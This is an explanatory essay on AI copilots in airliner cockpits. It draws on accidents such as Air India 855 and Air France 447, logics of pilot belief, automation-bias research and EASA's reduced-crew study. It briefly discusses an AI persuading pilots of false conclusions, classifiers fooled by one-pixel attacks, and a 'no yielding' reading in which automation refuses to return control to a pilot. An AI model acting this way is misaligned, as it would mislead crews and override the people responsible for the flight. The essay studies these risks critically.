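On the evening of 1 January 1978, an Air India Boeing 747 took off from Bombay for Dubai with 190 passengers and 23 crew. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the captain wished the controller a happy new year as the aircraft climbed through 2,400 feet in darkness. He received clearance to 8,000 feet and began a right turn, as the departure procedure required.

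The wings were level when the turn ended, but the captain's attitude director indicator still showed a bank to the right. This instrument displays an artificial horizon, and a pilot flying over the sea at night may have no real horizon to compare it with. Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, quotes the captain's first reaction: "What's happened here, my instrument..."

According to Alves and colleagues, the captain then said that his indicator had "toppled", meaning that it had lost its reference, and the first officer said that his had toppled too. In fact the first officer's indicator was working, and it showed the hard left bank that the captain was now commanding. The flight engineer tried to point the captain to other instruments, but the captain did not consult them. The aircraft rolled left and crashed into the sea, killing all 213 people aboard.

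The first officer had evidence that could have corrected the captain, but he mistook it for a second fault and so seemed to confirm that the instruments had failed. If both indicators had toppled, neither gave the captain a reason to bank left. Yet he banked left as though he trusted his indicator, even while talking as though he didn't. An AI copilot that only listened to him might have concluded that he had already found the fault.

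*Case Study Korean Air 8509* (Albright, 2014) describes a similar accident in 1999, involving a cargo 747 leaving London Stansted. The captain banked left and his indicator froze, showing no roll. He kept banking, although the first officer's indicator and the standby both showed that the bank was excessive. The flight engineer called out the problem, but the captain ignored him and the first officer said nothing. The aircraft crashed less than a minute after take-off, killing all four people aboard.

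That 747 also had a comparator, which sounds a warning when the attitude indicators disagree. It worked, but the captain ignored it as well. The warning means that at least one indicator is wrong, but the pilots have to work out which.

### Explaining and persuading

Researchers in explainable AI try to build systems that give understandable reasons for their outputs. In the 2018 slides, Rushby argues that this is not enough for a cockpit. Such work typically assumes a neutral listener who only needs to hear the reasons, but in an emergency the pilot is often fixed on a wrong idea, as on Air India 855. Rushby concludes that the machine needs a "theory of mind", a model of what the pilot believes. The machine must also take advice from the pilot, because the pilot is sometimes right, and Rushby cites Qantas 32 as an example.

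The description of explainable AI fits much of what Alves and colleagues propose. They want explanations of the form "since I saw event X in the context of Y, I took action Z". In one example, the pilot asks for the speed brakes, and the system answers that the airspeed is too high and asks whether the pilot is sure. That would help a pilot who had not looked at the airspeed, but a pilot whose own airspeed indicator had failed and was reading low would see a safe speed and conclude that the system was faulty.

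But Alves and colleagues also describe decision aids that let a pilot negotiate by adding considerations or changing how much weight each one gets. Some systems are harder to question, because a machine that outperforms people may have no explanation that people can easily follow. Alves and colleagues quote a Go expert's remark, "It's not a human move," about a winning move by the program AlphaGo.

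Pilots do become fixed on wrong ideas, but accidents can't show how often. When a colleague successfully corrects the captain, the flight usually lands safely and gets little attention. We also don't know whether the captain of Air India 855 would have resisted a good explanation, because nobody had time to give him one. One colleague agreed with him, and the other pointed to instruments the captain didn't look at.

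The 1992 crash of a Thai Airways flight into a mountain near Kathmandu unfolded more slowly. Flight Safety Australia's *A mountain in the mind* quotes the accident commission's view that the captain had "somehow got the impression" that the aircraft was south of the airport, when it was north of the airport and still flying north. The crew had been struggling with their flight management system. Shortly before the impact, the first officer asked, "Hey we are going north, (uh)?" His remark was correct and relevant, but he phrased it as a question and did not mention what lay to the north. A machine could have stated the position and the danger outright. These accidents support Rushby's claim that a crew member has to address the particular mistake, but they are weaker evidence that pilots in emergencies do not respond to reasons.

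Rushby suggests finding the mistake by running fault diagnosis on the model of the pilot's beliefs. The AI copilot would look for a false belief that would explain the pilot's behaviour, much as an engineer looks for a broken part that would explain a machine's. On Air India 855, the captain's steep left bank made no sense from level flight but would have made sense from a steep right bank. His indicator showed a right bank and the others did not, so it was the likely source of the error. A warning such as "your horizon has failed, use the standby" would have addressed that error directly, whereas a captain who thinks he is correcting a right bank may take a "bank angle" warning as a reason to keep rolling left.

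The machine may not always need to model the pilot's beliefs. Alves and colleagues point out that Air India 855 had several sources of correct attitude information, which automation could have used to mask the failure of the captain's instrument so that he never saw the false horizon. Masking the failure is simpler than changing the captain's mind, and it works in the few seconds available. It would not have helped near Kathmandu, where no single faulty display explains why the captain was wrong about his position. For errors like that, the machine would have to infer what the pilot was thinking, preferably early. Alves and colleagues recommend that the system keep the pilot informed of its view of the flight throughout, since in an emergency the pilot may not have time to take in a view very different from their own.

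On Qantas 32, the crew's assessment of the damage was better than the monitoring system's. When the system prompted them to correct a fuel imbalance, they declined to move fuel because they doubted that the damaged fuel system could carry it safely. By the checklist, they were omitting a required action. An AI copilot that assumed the checklist was correct and looked for a false belief to explain the omission would have wrongly attributed one to the crew and tried to persuade them to change a correct decision.

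A diagnosis of the disagreement would therefore have to include the machine's possible errors. Rushby's slide says only that the machine needs to take advice. To take advice, the machine would need to let the pilot tell it "the fuel lines may be cut" and change its plan in response. It would also have to distinguish this from the Air India 855 captain's announcement that his instrument had toppled, which was true but did not make his next action safe. In both cases the machine could ask the pilot for evidence and check it against independent sensors. Air India 855 had such sensors, but on Qantas 32 some of the evidence was the crew's judgement about damage that no sensor could fully describe.

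### A logic of knowledge and belief

Seth Ahrenbach and Alwyn Goodloe developed a logic of knowledge, belief and safe action to make inferences about pilots' beliefs precise enough for a computer to check. They applied it to four accidents: Air India 855, Birgenair 301 and Aeroperú 603 (both 1996), and Air France 447 (2009). Alves and colleagues reproduced the logic in a proof checker and criticised it in an appendix to the ARIAS report.

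In the logic, K(P) means that the pilot knows that P is true, and B(P) means that the pilot believes it. The arrow → means "implies" and ¬ means "not". S(P, Q) means that the condition P, which makes the action Q safe, is met and that Q is a safe thing to do. The main axioms are these:

| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| K(P) → P | What a pilot knows is true. |
| B(P) → ¬B(¬P) | A pilot does not believe both a statement and its opposite. |
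| K(P) → B(P) | A pilot believes what they know. |
| B(P) → B(K(P)) | A pilot who believes something also believes that they know it. |
| Q → B(S(P, Q)) | A pilot does something only if they believe it is safe. |

The logic leaves out the axiom of negative introspection, ¬K(P) → K(¬K(P)), under which people who don't know something know that they don't know it.

For Air India 855, let P be "all the artificial horizons show a steep right bank" and let Q be "the pilot commands a steep left bank". The argument then runs as follows:

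1. P was false, because only the captain's indicator showed a right bank. Nobody can know something false, so the captain did not know P.
2. The captain did Q. He therefore believed that Q was safe, which required him to believe P. By the fourth axiom, he also believed that he knew P.
3. If he had known that he did not know P, he would have believed that he did not know it. He believed the opposite, and he could not believe both. So he did not know that he did not know P.

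Together, steps 1 and 3 give

$$\neg K(P) \wedge \neg K(\neg K(P))$$

which is a failure of negative introspection. The captain lacked a piece of knowledge that he needed and was unaware of lacking it. Ahrenbach and Goodloe analyse the other three accidents in the same way, and recommend preventing such accidents by making pilots more aware of what they don't know.

### Problems with the logic

Alves and colleagues confirmed that each step follows from the axioms but found the result unconvincing. They first objected that nothing in the logic connects the proposition about the horizons to the left bank. If they replaced P with "today is Christmas Day", which was also false on 1 January, they could use the same proof to blame the crash on the captain's ignorance of the date.

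In the version Alves and colleagues wrote into the proof checker, the last axiom in the table holds for any P, including a contradiction such as "the aircraft is banked and is not banked". A pilot who did anything would then have to believe a contradiction, which the second axiom rules out. Because the axioms conflict, they can be used to prove any statement, including that the captain never banked left.

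A related version of the logic, described in *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer* (Ahrenbach, 2018), repairs this by giving every action its own safety precondition, so an unrelated fact can no longer stand in for the state of the instruments. Ahrenbach also proves that this version is sound, meaning its axioms cannot lead from true statements to false ones. To use it, somebody has to go through a flight safety manual, write out a precondition for each action, and divide continuous readings into ranges, such as a nose-up attitude of 0 to 10 degrees.

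Alves and colleagues' second objection is that false belief is a better explanation. It follows from the same axioms that the captain believed P and that P was false, regardless of what he knew about his own knowledge. The two explanations also suggest different remedies. Automation can correct a false belief by masking the bad instrument or challenging the action, while telling pilots to be more aware of their ignorance gives them nothing specific to check.

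Two of the other accidents fit the introspection account badly. Birgenair 301 had a blocked pitot tube, one of the probes that measure airspeed, and Aeroperú 603 took off with maintenance tape over the ports that sense air pressure. According to Alves and colleagues, both crews knew their instruments were faulty. They could not fly safely without the data, which is a different problem from not realising that the data were bad.

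The third objection concerns the axiom B(P) → B(K(P)), which means that people believe they know whatever they believe. Alves and colleagues call it non-standard and say that it reverses axiom L2 from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). But their appendix gives L2 in two forms. The first, B(P) → K(B(P)), means that if you believe something, you know that you believe it. The second, B(K(P)) → B(P), means that if you believe that you know something, you believe it.

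Aucher (2014), in *Principles of Knowledge, Belief and Conditional Belief*, a survey of such axioms, credits Hintikka with the first form. The disputed axiom has the same starting point as L2 but ends with a belief about knowledge rather than knowledge about a belief, so it is not the reverse of L2. Aucher also lists the disputed axiom as an established principle and considers it hardly controversial when "belief" means complete certainty, because what people are certain of seems to them to be knowledge. It is much less plausible for weak belief, which only requires thinking something more likely than not.

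So "non-standard" is too harsh, but the axiom may not apply to the captain. It applies if he was certain the aircraft was in a right bank, even though he had just said that something was wrong with his instrument. If he half doubted the display and was reacting to it in haste, the axiom does not apply and the proof fails at step 2.

Alves and colleagues also find it contrived to leave out negative introspection and then blame accidents on its absence. Aucher again defends the omission. Most philosophers, including Hintikka, reject the axiom because anyone with a mistaken belief is a counterexample. A professor who is certain that a Tuesday seminar is on Thursday does not know that she doesn't know the day. Adding the axiom to the others would also make knowledge and belief the same, so pilots would know everything they believed.

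This defence preserves the logic but weakens its diagnosis. If everyone who is certain of something false fails at negative introspection, then "failing at negative introspection" is just another way to say "being certain and wrong". Telling pilots to improve their negative introspection is then the same as telling them not to be mistaken.

As an alternative, Alves and colleagues sketch a small computer model in which the pilot's beliefs may not keep up with changes in the aircraft's state. They programmed a much simplified version of Air France 447 and used a model checker, a program that searches possible sequences of events, to look for one that ended in a stall. It found one with four steps. The airspeed probes become blocked, which disconnects the autopilot and removes the stall protection. The pilot notices the disconnection but still believes the protection is working, pulls back on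 the stick, and stalls the aircraft. They wrote the pilot's mistake into the model themselves, so the result shows that the method is feasible but doesn't explain the accident.

One of Ahrenbach's ideas holds despite these objections. A first officer or flight computer can use a pilot's control inputs to infer something about what the pilot thinks the aircraft is doing. On Air India 855, the captain's inputs were a better guide to his beliefs than what he said.

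### When the machine is wrong

A bad sensor can mislead an AI copilot just as it can mislead a captain. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of readings from one faulty sensor. If an AI copilot on Air India 855 had taken its attitude data from the captain's faulty indicator, it would have reached the same false conclusion he did.

A machine-learning system may also perform badly while reporting that it is performing well when conditions differ from those in its training data. Alves and colleagues note that conventional neural networks have no principled measure of how certain they are. They cite an experiment in which Su and colleagues fooled image classifiers on 73.8 per cent of images by changing a single pixel in each. The classifiers' average confidence in their wrong answers was 98.7 per cent. An algorithm chose the pixels to cause errors, which ordinary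 weather would not do, but the result is still a reason to distrust a confidence figure on a cockpit display unless somebody has checked that the system is right as often as the figure implies.

Rushby suggests using a second learned system to check whether the current inputs resemble anything in the training data and to look for implausible changes over time, such as a stop sign that becomes a birdcage for a single frame. Rushby says in the slides that there is no evidence yet that this works. Even a working check would tend to raise doubts about the AI copilot's advice when the pilot most needed it, because serious emergencies are rare and varied.

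Language models may have particular trouble in the seconds after something like Air India's instrument failure. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents on aircraft emergency procedures, cites earlier findings that such models predict flight paths less well in highly dynamic phases of flight, and more slowly than conventional prediction models. The benchmark therefore leaves flying to the pilot and gives the model parts of the monitoring pilot's job, such as interpreting the aircraft's state, diagnosing faults and carrying out procedures. The simulated pilot gives an instruction at the start and does not intervene again. This is a sensible test of whether a model can follow a procedure, but it can't show what the model would do if the pilot disagreed or had misread the situation.

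A machine that can find the explanation most likely to change a pilot's mind, as Rushby proposes, could also persuade the pilot of something false. Such a machine might have saved Air India 855, but it might also have persuaded the crew of Qantas 32 to move fuel through a damaged system. Better persuasion makes a crew safer only if the machine is right more often than the pilot when they disagree, and those disagreements arise in unusual cases, for which there is the least evidence.

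Designers can reduce this risk by having the machine present evidence that the pilot can check. For example, it could say "The standby horizon shows 40 degrees left," which directs the pilot to an independent instrument, instead of "Roll right," which the pilot would have to take on trust. The pilot still has to look at the instrument, which the captain of Air India 855 did not do.

### Automation bias

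Pilots often don't check the evidence themselves. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking out and weighing evidence. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not report it, and errors of commission, in which they follow the machine's advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues had 25 professional airline pilots fly a simulator in which some of the automation failed. In one event, a false message warned of an engine fire while the other engine indications stayed normal. Pilots shut the engine down, and some later remembered supporting signs that the simulator had never shown. Such false memories would make it hard for an airline to learn from pilots' reports how often wrong advice had misled them. Pilots who felt personally accountable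 for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but instructions meant to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, used a simulated flight task to test whether students would do better without an automated aid. Some had an aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and the others had only the instruments, which were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it missed the event about 41 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though they had learned in training that the instruments were reliable. However, the students were not pilots, and no lives were at risk.

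The form of the advice also matters. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, studied icing, which is a good test of wrong advice because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite responses. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what to do. Both aids helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots who had them did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. This supports giving pilots evidence rather than instructions, at least when the system might be wrong.

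Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea with more recent designs in *Beyond Recommendations*. In simulated diversions with 32 professional pilots, they compared a system that recommended an airport with one that supplied relevant information continuously during the flight. Continuous support helped the pilots consider factors the system could not take into account, which the Qantas 32 crew had to do on their own. Adding recommendations made decisions faster but could interrupt the pilots' own reasoning.

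These aids displayed a message, an instruction or a ranking but couldn't answer objections, and a pilot who doubted them could ignore them. If an AI copilot answered objections in fluent speech, pilots might find its wrong advice harder to resist, or its answers might expose the weak point in its reasoning. We can't tell from the older experiments which effect would be stronger.

Adding a second person does not seem to prevent automation bias. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss problems that the automation did not report, and just as likely to follow its directions when other information contradicted them. Training that specifically addressed automation bias reduced the second kind of error but not the first. A pilot with this training might therefore be better at rejecting an AI copilot's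 bad advice, but no better at noticing when it had failed to give a warning.

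## Automation that disconnects, and pilots who cannot take over

Engineers call today's autopilots fail-stop because they usually switch off when their data conflict. A fail-operational system keeps working despite a fault.

### The premise behind disconnection

The argument for fail-stop is that automation can do harm by carrying on with bad data. BEA, the French air-accident authority, studied 13 flights on which Airbus A330s and A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. Its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) describes two cases in which the autothrust stayed on and the engine speed fluctuated between 48 and 100 per cent, and two in which crews re-engaged the autopilot when two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong. An autopilot using wrong airspeeds may move the controls in ways that don't suit the aircraft's real speed.

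Alves and colleagues point out that safety assessments assume disconnection is safe and mostly do not examine what happens afterwards. This presumes that whenever the automation disconnects, a pilot is in the seat, awake, free to pay attention, and able to fly the aircraft in whatever condition it is in.

Certification guidance for large aircraft allows a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours, but a "major" one, which the crew should be able to handle, about once in 100,000. The safety model for the A330 classed a loss of airspeed information as major, on the assumption that the pilots would keep control, quickly recognise the fault, and set a suitable pitch and thrust if necessary. If airspeed loss happened once in 100,000 flight hours and killed everyone on board whenever the pilots failed to recover, crews could fail only about once in 10,000 times without exceeding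 the catastrophic limit.

Fail-operational automation does not depend on the pilot being able to take over, but it has to work for much longer. Alves and colleagues note that engineers often assess a critical system over a short period, such as the few minutes of a landing. If faults occur at a constant low rate λ per hour, the chance of one in *t* hours is about λ*t*. The same equipment is therefore about 200 times as likely to fail when it is needed for a whole ten-hour flight as when it is needed only for a three-minute landing.

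### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. It carried three pilots so they could take turns resting. At about 02:02 UTC the captain left the cockpit without giving the two copilots specific instructions for crossing the storm zone ahead. Eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes that measure airspeed.

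| Time (UTC) | Aircraft and automation | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the autothrust. The aircraft rolls right. | The pilot flying says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up. |
| 02:10:10 | The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. | The pilot monitoring asks, "What is that?" |
| 02:10:16 | The nose is rising towards 11 degrees. | The pilot monitoring says, "we've lost the speeds". |
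| 02:10:36 | The left-hand airspeed display is correct again and shows 223 knots, about 50 fewer than before. | The pilot monitoring has asked several times for a descent. The pilot flying lowers the nose, but too little to stop the climb. |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. | The pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls the nose up. |
| 02:11:42 | The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The stall warning stops. | The captain returns. |
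| 02:14:28 | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea. | |

The angle at which a wing meets the air is called the angle of attack. When that angle is too steep, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. In the A330's normal control law, software keeps the angle of attack within limits. When the airspeed readings disagreed, the flight computers switched to alternate law, which lacks that protection. The pilot monitoring read out the change, but BEA thinks the pilot flying may not have understood what it meant. He may have believed the aircraft could not stall.

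Everyone on board died. Neither copilot ever mentioned the stall warning, and nobody in the cockpit formally identified the stall.

### What the disconnection caused and what the crew did

The disconnection left the pilots with an aircraft rolling to the right in light turbulence and a control law they had never practised flying by hand at high altitude. The pilot flying's inputs, not the disconnection, made the aircraft climb to about 38,000 feet, where it lost speed and stalled. When BEA's investigators ran a simulation without those inputs, the aircraft gradually rolled to the left while its pitch and altitude changed little.

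The crew had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, which involves setting a known pitch and thrust, but neither copilot called for it. Crews on the 13 other flights did not apply it either, as far as the recordings and their own accounts show. They still stayed within the aircraft's limits and, apart from some deliberate descents, kept their altitude within about a thousand feet.

Those flights are the best evidence for the premise, since pilots coped even without following the procedure. But they are far too few to show that crews fail only once in 10,000 times. Even if crews failed in a fifth of such events, 13 recoveries in a row would happen about one time in twenty. BEA also chose flights for which it had enough data, so the 13 aren't a random sample.

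The automation also kept affecting the pilots after it had stopped flying. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show a pilot how to steer, disappeared and came back several times. When it returned just before the long stall warning, it indicated a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, and BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow it. The crew received no message that the airspeed readings were inconsistent, but they did receive one that gave a maximum speed. That message, the noise of the air and the shaking of the aircraft may have persuaded him that he was flying too fast.

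The stall warning misled the crew in a different way. The computers treat the angle of attack as invalid when the measured speed drops below 60 knots, and the warning then stops. When the pilot flying finally lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning came back.

BEA attributes most of the direct causes to what happened in the cockpit, but it criticises the safety model rather than concluding that these two pilots were simply bad at their jobs. The model relies on the crew to control the aircraft first and then diagnose the fault. On this flight, the pilots' failure to control the aircraft also kept them from diagnosing the fault, so both safeguards failed.

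### Why a sudden return of control is hard

Startle is a reflex to something sudden, such as a loud alarm, while surprise is a reaction to something unexpected. BEA considers surprise at the disconnection normal for any crew, and attributes the pilot flying's first large inputs partly to startle. It has more difficulty explaining why he kept pulling. Before the disconnection, he had wanted to climb above the clouds, and he may have continued with that plan, more or less consciously.

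The crew of a TAM A330 had a similar shock in 2003. When their probes iced over and the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the control would go. They pushed the nose down hard in response to the stall warnings, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet over four rough minutes. So startle explains only the bad first few seconds of the accident.

Noise made the situation harder for the crew of Air France 447. In the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the long stall warning, another alert sounded for 34 seconds. People under a heavy workload can fail to register an alarm, especially if it contradicts what they see. In the similar events BEA studied, almost all the crews that heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant.

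A pilot who has been supervising automation may also be slow to work out what is going on, a problem researchers call being out of the loop. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), using a navigation task in which an expert system made some or all of the decisions. When the system failed, people who had only supervised it understood the situation less well and took longer to decide. Those who had kept more control were less affected.

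Automation can also hide a problem until it becomes too large to handle. In 1997, the autopilot on Comair Flight 3272, a turboprop, compensated for the effects of ice on the wings as the aircraft slowed. It then disconnected, and the aircraft rolled out of control and crashed near Detroit, killing all 29 people aboard. A pilot flying by hand might have felt the controls getting heavier. Air France 447 is a poor example of automation hiding a problem, because its autopilot had only been countering light turbulence and the probes iced up within seconds.

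### Ironies of Automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the tasks the designers cannot automate. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

People are bad at both monitoring automation and taking over from it. They struggle to keep watching for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Taking over requires practice, which they no longer get because the machine does the work. It may also require more skill than usual, since something has gone wrong. An operator who has just taken over also needs time to learn the process's recent history and where it is heading, which they would already know if they had been controlling it by hand.

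Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

Later evidence mostly supports her, although hand-flying skills have held up better than one might expect. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

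Training may not fully prepare pilots for emergencies that surprise them. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as a stall, either in the familiar form from training or unexpectedly. The pilots responded well to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied much more.

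On Air France 447, the pilot flying had logged 368 hours in six months, but only 16 landings and 18 take-offs. Most of those hours would have been in cruise with the autopilot on. According to the BEA, neither copilot had any in-flight training in flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. They had never had much chance to learn these skills, so they may have lacked them from the start rather than lost them. More hand-flying near the ground would not necessarily have helped.

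### Letting go and handing over

A pilot handing over control verbally can wait if the other pilot is busy, but an autopilot disconnects whenever the fault occurs, and the pilots find out afterwards.

The pilot flying on Air France 447 said "I have the controls", the usual words for accepting a handover, but the autopilot had already disconnected and he knew almost nothing about the state of the aircraft. Later handovers between the pilots went no better. At 02:11:37 the pilot monitoring said "controls to the left" and took over, but the pilot flying took control back almost at once without saying anything. Near the end, both were moving their sidesticks at the same time, in a cockpit where one pilot cannot easily see what the other is doing with the stick.

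A proper handover takes surprisingly long. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes what should happen when a pilot returns from a planned rest during the cruise. The pilot must first get over sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, which can last up to 35 minutes. Meanwhile, they can review the aircraft's status pages and the latest weather. The pilot who has been flying then briefs them on what happened during the rest, and the two agree who will do what.

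Suppose an AI copilot followed the same rule as a human one and kept the flying task until the pilot accepted it. This would satisfy the principle of Alves and colleagues that the pilot or the machine must always have accepted responsibility for flying. The machine could prompt the pilot to take over, then repeat the prompt more loudly, but it would have to keep flying if nobody responded. Its designers therefore couldn't have it disconnect when a fault was difficult. For every fault that left the aircraft controllable, they would have to decide what the machine should do while it waited.

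The rule would close the authority gap, but it wouldn't guarantee that the pilot was ready, since a startled pilot might accept control by reflex. The system could require the pilot to read back the aircraft's pitch and speed before handing over control, but a pilot with good reason to take over immediately would find this frustrating. The rule also can't keep a failed computer working, so the system would need backups. Some autopilots now stay engaged through a loss of airspeed data, which removes one reason to disconnect.

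### When the only pilot is unavailable

European rules require two pilots on commercial jets. The news site Travel Tomorrow reports that between 2019 and 2022, Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for approval of extended minimum-crew operations. One pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. Single-pilot operations, with one pilot for the whole flight, are a more distant idea.

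EASA commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study both ideas. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They mostly assessed extended minimum-crew operations, with rest periods of up to 150 minutes, and made only a preliminary assessment of single-pilot flight. Rutten and colleagues describe several hazards that could prevent a lone pilot from taking over from the automation.

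| The pilot is... | Why this can happen | Could the pilot answer the automation? |
|---|---|---|
| Overloaded | A complex failure adds troubleshooting to flying, navigating and using the radio | Yes, but perhaps only to say "not now" |
| Asleep | Long, quiet periods alone are tiring and boring | Perhaps not, and a pilot who wakes may be groggy |
| Out of the seat | Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average | Only after getting back and finding out what has changed |
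| Ill | Medical checks cannot predict more than half of incapacitations | No, or the answer may not make sense |
| Fighting a fire | Finding the source can mean isolating systems one by one, in a mask and goggles | Perhaps, but the fire may spread meanwhile |

A busy pilot may want the automation to hold the aircraft steady and keep quiet, but an unconscious pilot needs it to call for help and perhaps land. The automation would have to tell these cases apart, possibly from the pilot's silence alone.

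In extended minimum-crew operations, somebody can at least wake the resting pilot, but this takes time. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds in which they can still act usefully. Rutten and colleagues are unsure that the resting pilot could wake up, realise what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time. They assume that a suitable aircraft would begin an emergency descent automatically.

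### EASA's conclusion and the response

Rutten and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". Pilot incapacitation was one of the main problems. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, a colleague took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, and about 90 seconds on average. Rutten's team found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. Software could monitor for strange control inputs, but a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for long stretches of the cruise. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that may be too late, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

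Fatigue was also a problem. In the simulator, 80 per cent of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. Sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, makes it harder to solve this by waking the other pilot. Some participants thought it unrealistic to expect a captain woken in an emergency to wait out a fixed recovery time.

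Cross-checking may be the hardest to replace. An aircraft system could check some predictable actions, such as entering a setting that should match the flight plan, but the researchers found no way to check every decision. In one experiment, a pilot flying alone chose an unsuitable airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only when the other pilot returned.

The researchers found that nobody can yet show that flying with one pilot in cruise is as safe as today's cockpit arrangement, but they did not show that it is less safe. Manufacturers had not given them details of several planned systems, so they could not judge how well those would work. One pilot may already take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes in the seat, so today's flights don't always have two alert pilots. But a 150-minute absence is much longer, and the burden of proof is on those who want to change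 the rules.

EASA had already pushed its decision on reduced crews back from 2027 to 2030, as Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* reported in January 2025. EASA now plans to focus on "smart cockpit" technology, including monitors for alertness and incapacitation, and wants evidence that it helps in two-pilot operations first. This order makes sense for an incapacitation monitor, because the other pilot can notice its false alarms and missed cases. American airline rules also require at least two pilots.

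Airbus has argued that its new technology would let crews organise their time in the cockpit better during the cruise, according to Travel Tomorrow. After the study came out, Dubois reported in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly, which develops advanced cockpit automation, might stay at the research stage for the coming years because regulators did not support them.

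Pilots' unions welcomed the result. In Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the international pilots' federation IFALPA called it "a clear validation" of their safety concerns, but not a final verdict. FLYER reported a similar view from the European Cockpit Association. The International Transport Workers' Federation more bluntly describes any reduction in the number of pilots as "cost-cutting sold as innovation" on its campaign page, *Safety Starts With 2*. Rutten and colleagues, however, expected no significant savings from extended minimum-crew operations unless regulators also let pilots work longer shifts, and they found no sign that regulators planned to.

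## What it can mean for automation never to give up

If the pilot flying collapses while the other pilot is asleep, Rutten and colleagues want the autopilot to keep an otherwise working aircraft under safe control until the second pilot can take over. Alves and colleagues make a stronger demand, which they call "never give up". They write that a reduced-crew system may have to "fly the aircraft in conditions that are beyond what is certified, or indeed certifiable".

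### Five readings of the demand

Engineers could take the phrase in at least five ways, and each would have them build something different.

| Reading | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accepted handover | The automation does not disconnect until a pilot has accepted the flying task. |
| Continuous responsibility | At every moment, either a pilot or the automation has accepted the flying task. |
| Best attempt | When no pilot can take over, the automation keeps flying as well as it can, even outside its certified envelope. |
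| Guaranteed success | The automation always gets the aircraft down safely. |
| No yielding | The automation keeps control even when a pilot wants it back. |

Accepted handover and continuous responsibility differ if a pilot faints while flying by hand. The automation was already off, so it has not broken any rule about disconnecting, but nobody is flying the aircraft. Continuous responsibility would require the automation to detect this and take over.

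The ARIAS paper supports the first three readings. Rushby treats a spoken-style handover as the least that automation should do, and adds that such automation cannot then give up, so it has to cope with inconsistent data, limits on its authority and situations nobody foresaw. Alves and colleagues think a monitor could check continuous responsibility, which is a principle of crew resource management. Their sentence about uncertified conditions describes the best attempt.

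They do not promise that the automation will succeed. They write that there is no safe way to fly at high altitude without airspeed data, and suggest only that the system could "offer" to hold the aircraft steady. They also say that the system must "take final responsibility for safety", which is easy to misread as a guarantee. In the vocabulary they borrow from Flemisch, responsibility means answering for a result, and someone can do that even if they could not have guaranteed it.

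They do not support reading "never give up" as a general rule that automation should never yield, either. They want pilots to be able to override the system and record a disagreement for engineers to study later, but they leave open whether the system should ever lock a pilot out.

### United 232

Alves and colleagues illustrate the demand with two accidents, Air France 447 and United Airlines Flight 232. The crew of United 232 flew for 44 minutes with no working flight controls.

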